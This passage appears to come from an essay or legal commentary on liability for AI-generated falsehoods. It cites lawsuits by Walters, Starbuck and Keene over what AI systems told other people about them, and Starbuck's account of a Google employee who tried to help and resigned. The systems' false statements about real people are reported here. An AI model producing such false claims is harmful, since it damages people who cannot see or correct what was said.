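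The case for such a duty is strongest when the person harmed is not the user. Walters, Starbuck and Keene are suing over what a system told other people. A warning to those people doesn't give the subject of a false story a chance to check it, and the subject may never find out what it said. A subject who does find out can only complain to the company and hope that someone there can fix it. Starbuck says that a Google employee contacted him on the day of his first public complaint. By his account, she wrote in February 2024 that she had tried to help without success and had resigned the day before.
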